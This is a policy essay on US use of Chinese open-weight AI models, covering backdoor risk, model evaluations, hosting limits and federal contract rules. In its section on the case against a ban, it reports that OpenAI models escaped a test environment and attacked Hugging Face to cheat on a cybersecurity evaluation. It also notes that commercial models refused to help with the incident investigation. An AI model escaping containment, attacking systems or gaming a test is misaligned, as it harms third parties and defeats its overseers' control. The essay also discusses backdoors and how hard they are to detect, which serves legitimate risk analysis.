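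- set a standard for where models may come from
- create an AI bill of materials
- evaluate Chinese models systematically
- build an American open-weight AI initiative

None of these would ban Chinese models from private business in general. The coding company could keep using one for its own commercial software, but not for a federal contract.

Systematic evaluation is worth doing even though it can miss things, because tests are reasonably good at finding ordinary weaknesses, such as a model that is easy to hijack. Most companies can't afford to test every release themselves, so public results for each major Chinese model would help them even if no one could rule out a backdoor.

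A ban also depends on provenance records, because a customer can't avoid a base model that the vendor hasn't named, as with Composer 2. Guidance for such records already exists. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) describes a voluntary joint document from CISA and its partners in the other G7 countries and the European Union on what an AI bill of materials should contain. A supplier that doesn't want to name its base model can ignore the guidance.

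### The case against a ban

Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, gives three reasons for American companies to use Chinese open-weight models. The models are cheaper, companies can run them on their own hardware, and they have proved capable at security work. Uren concludes that an outright government ban doesn't make sense.

His example is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. The company investigated it with GLM-5.2 after commercial models refused to help. The intruders were OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation. GLM-5.2 helped staff reconstruct the timeline, work out which credentials the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

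This was a fairly safe use for a model that nobody could fully clear. The model read a log on Hugging Face's own machines, and staff could check its findings against that log. A backdoored model might still have left out an important entry, and staff who checked only its reported findings could have missed that.

The episode is strong evidence that defenders need a capable model that they can host themselves and that will work with attack code. It is weaker evidence that the model must be Chinese, since an American open-weight model of similar ability would have done as well. The two sides disagree less on this than it may appear. The committees say in *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026) that they are examining whether American strategy forces defenders to choose between expensive or restricted American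 models and cheap Chinese ones. The November report then found that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market wanted.

A ban today would therefore be very disruptive. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall cites Mozilla's finding that seven of the ten most-used models in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, were Chinese and open-weight. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and it probably attracts buyers who care about price.

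Some people on both sides also have money at stake. Uren cites an Axios source who said that leading American AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Hugging Face, whose experience opponents of a ban often quote, has a financial interest in preventing one.

### What test results say about country

A developer's country is not a good guide to a model's security, because Chinese models perform differently from one another in tests. Agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were far easier to hijack than agents built on American models in 2025, while none of the public attacks that CAISI tried in 2026 hijacked GLM-5.2. Some of that difference could be due to the year between the tests, but GLM-5.2 also appeared more robust against both hijacking and jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models when CAISI compared them directly.

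GLM-5.2 was still less robust than the American models in that comparison, but the American models had their vendors' filters on, so the results can't separate the effect of the country from the effect of the filters.

Comparisons among open-weight models are more useful here. In Cisco's tests, conversational jailbreaks succeeded at least as often against Mistral Large-2, from France, and Meta's Llama 3.3 as against the Qwen and DeepSeek models. In Veracode's tests of generated code, two Chinese models beat several Western ones. A company that replaced a Chinese model with a Western open-weight one without testing either might well end up with the weaker model.

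Some evidence supports judging a model by its developer's country. When Google DeepMind attacked models with tailored hijacks, the Chinese models from three developers all did very badly and Google's best model did well. Country alone would have predicted this result, but the fact that the Chinese models were open-weight would have predicted it equally well. Country is also a better guide to political slant in a model's answers than to how easily strangers can hijack it. The slant in Chinese models follows from Chinese law and shows up repeatedly in tests.

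None of these results addresses the committee's main fear. A state that planted a backdoor would have good reason to make the model robust against everyone else's attacks, so GLM-5.2's good result on hijacking provides almost no evidence about sabotage.

### How much a clean search is worth

Much of the dispute comes down to what a company should believe after looking for a backdoor and finding none. Let π be the probability of a backdoor before the search, and *s* the chance that the search would find one if it were there. If the search raises no false alarms and finds nothing, the probability of a backdoor becomes

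π(1 − *s*) / (1 − π*s*)

Suppose π, the probability of a backdoor before the search, is 1%. If the search catches 90% of backdoors, a clean result lowers the probability to about 0.1%. If it catches only 10%, the probability is still about 0.9%, so the company has learned almost nothing.

Published detection rates come mostly from backdoors that researchers planted in small models. A capable state would presumably design its backdoor to escape the published methods, so *s* could be close to zero in the case that worries the committee. The decision then depends mostly on π, which the developer's country can affect. A government that can secretly compel a developer makes a backdoor more likely, even if the developer has done nothing wrong so far.

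It is hard to say how much more likely a backdoor is, since there seem to be no known real cases. A developer that publishes its weights gives every foreign laboratory a permanent copy to examine. If Beijing wants the world to depend on Chinese models, as the committee argues, it has a strong reason not to risk a discovery that would end their use abroad. A backdoor in a popular general release therefore seems unlikely to be worth the risk, but this is an argument about motives, and a state might decide differently in a war.

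### Whether hosting limits contain what remains

Running the model locally addresses the flow of data to the developer, which was much of the US Department of Homeland Security's reason for ordering civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. According to Bot Mutiny, the order warns that DeepSeek's servers are in China, that its service collects personal data and may track users, and that prompts could reach the Chinese government. These concerns don't apply to weights on a server that can't reach the internet. The order also warns that the models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities, which remains a concern when they are hosted locally.

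Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including an agent's permissions and its sandbox. This is a good argument for the coding company's sandbox trial, where a backdoored model could damage only a disposable copy of a repository. It is less convincing for code suggestions, because the model's output is meant to leave the server and enter the product. For those suggestions, the company relies on its code review, which has to catch accidental flaws anyway but might miss a subtle deliberate one.

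Limits on hosting are least reassuring where one wrong action could do irreversible harm, such as in software that can open a circuit breaker on a power grid. If the harm is large enough, even a 0.1% chance of a backdoor may be unacceptable. The committee's proposal to exclude Chinese models from sensitive infrastructure functions is therefore much easier to defend than a ban on Chinese coding assistants. But much of this reasoning also applies to American models. Attackers hijacked all 13 models in the public competition, so no current model from any country should have unsupervised control of a circuit breaker.

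### Whether dependence is a security question

The comparison with Huawei is weaker for a model that a company has already downloaded. Neither the Chinese government nor the developer can switch it off, even if China stops exports or the developer changes the licence. Replacing the model takes engineers' time, but it doesn't require crews to work on cell towers, as replacing Huawei equipment does.

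For a single company, this looks more like an ordinary business continuity problem than a security one, and a tested fallback solves most of it. But if cheap Chinese models drive American open-weight developers out of the market, the country may have no alternative in a crisis, even if every company made a sensible choice. An intake review can't detect this, because it examines one model for one company. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies and utilities will always ignore security in pursuit of lower initial costs. "Always" seems too strong, but no company has much reason to pay for a national alternative by itself.

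So the coding company can reasonably use a Chinese model under the same limits as any other, with a somewhat higher estimate of the risk of sabotage, for work where its controls could contain the damage. Whether the country should subsidise an alternative or restrict demand for Chinese models is for governments to decide, and they would need more than a company's test results to do so.

### The rules in late 2026

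A private American company may use Chinese models for its own commercial work, unless a contract or some other rule forbids it. The main federal restrictions apply to government bodies and their suppliers:

| Rule | In force since | What it restricts | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 of the 2026 defence act | December 2025 | The Pentagon's use of AI from DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer and other covered developers, and contractors' use of it in defence work | The Secretary of Defense may grant waivers, including for research |
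| DHS order on DeepSeek | July 2026, published in October | Civilian agencies' purchase and use of DeepSeek products and of other companies' products built on them | National security systems; agencies may request exceptions |
| Contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA) | October 2026 | Language models that contractors supply to the government | A contractor's purely internal use |

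Lawyers' accounts of the defence act's reach differ somewhat. Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* says it covers systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The law firm Freshfields says it mainly targets DeepSeek and High Flyer, but contractors have to look into the origin and ownership of any AI they use. A defence contractor therefore shouldn't assume Qwen is acceptable just because the act doesn't name it.

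The DHS order names only DeepSeek, and The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) points out that it doesn't ban private use. It can still affect suppliers. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*, about an earlier order under the same law, explains that a contract clause forbids contractors to use an excluded product in performing the contract. They also have to check a government website for new orders. If the coding company sold software to a civilian agency, it would need to know whether any of its tools contained a renamed DeepSeek model.

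The GSA clause treats models differently depending on how much their developers publish. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors need not pass the clause's origin and foreign-control requirements on to suppliers of fully open models, whose training code and data are public. The exception doesn't cover models released only as weights. This makes some sense, since public training data gives an inspector something to check beyond the weights. Nvidia, commenting on an earlier draft, wanted obligations to "follow the data, not the model's authorship". The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* confirms that the clause doesn't apply when a contractor uses a language model only in its own internal systems.

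Congress has considered going further with the No Adversarial AI Act, which would keep all AI from foreign adversaries out of federal systems. The bill had not passed by 19 October, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The November report's recommendations are not law either.

Many state and foreign restrictions date from early 2025 and cover DeepSeek's own service. The Governor of Virginia's *EO 46* barred DeepSeek's applications from state equipment and networks, and Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) describes executive action in Texas and New York. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked access on their computers in the same month as Virginia. Rules written about an application may not cover a downloaded and renamed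 model, so a company that works for one of these governments should ask it whether they do.

A government customer may reject a model even if its developer is American. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that a federal appeals court backed the Defense Department's removal of the American developer Anthropic from its supply chain under the same law that DHS used against DeepSeek. A company with government customers should therefore record which models it may use on each contract, whatever country they come from, and check that list whenever a new order appears.
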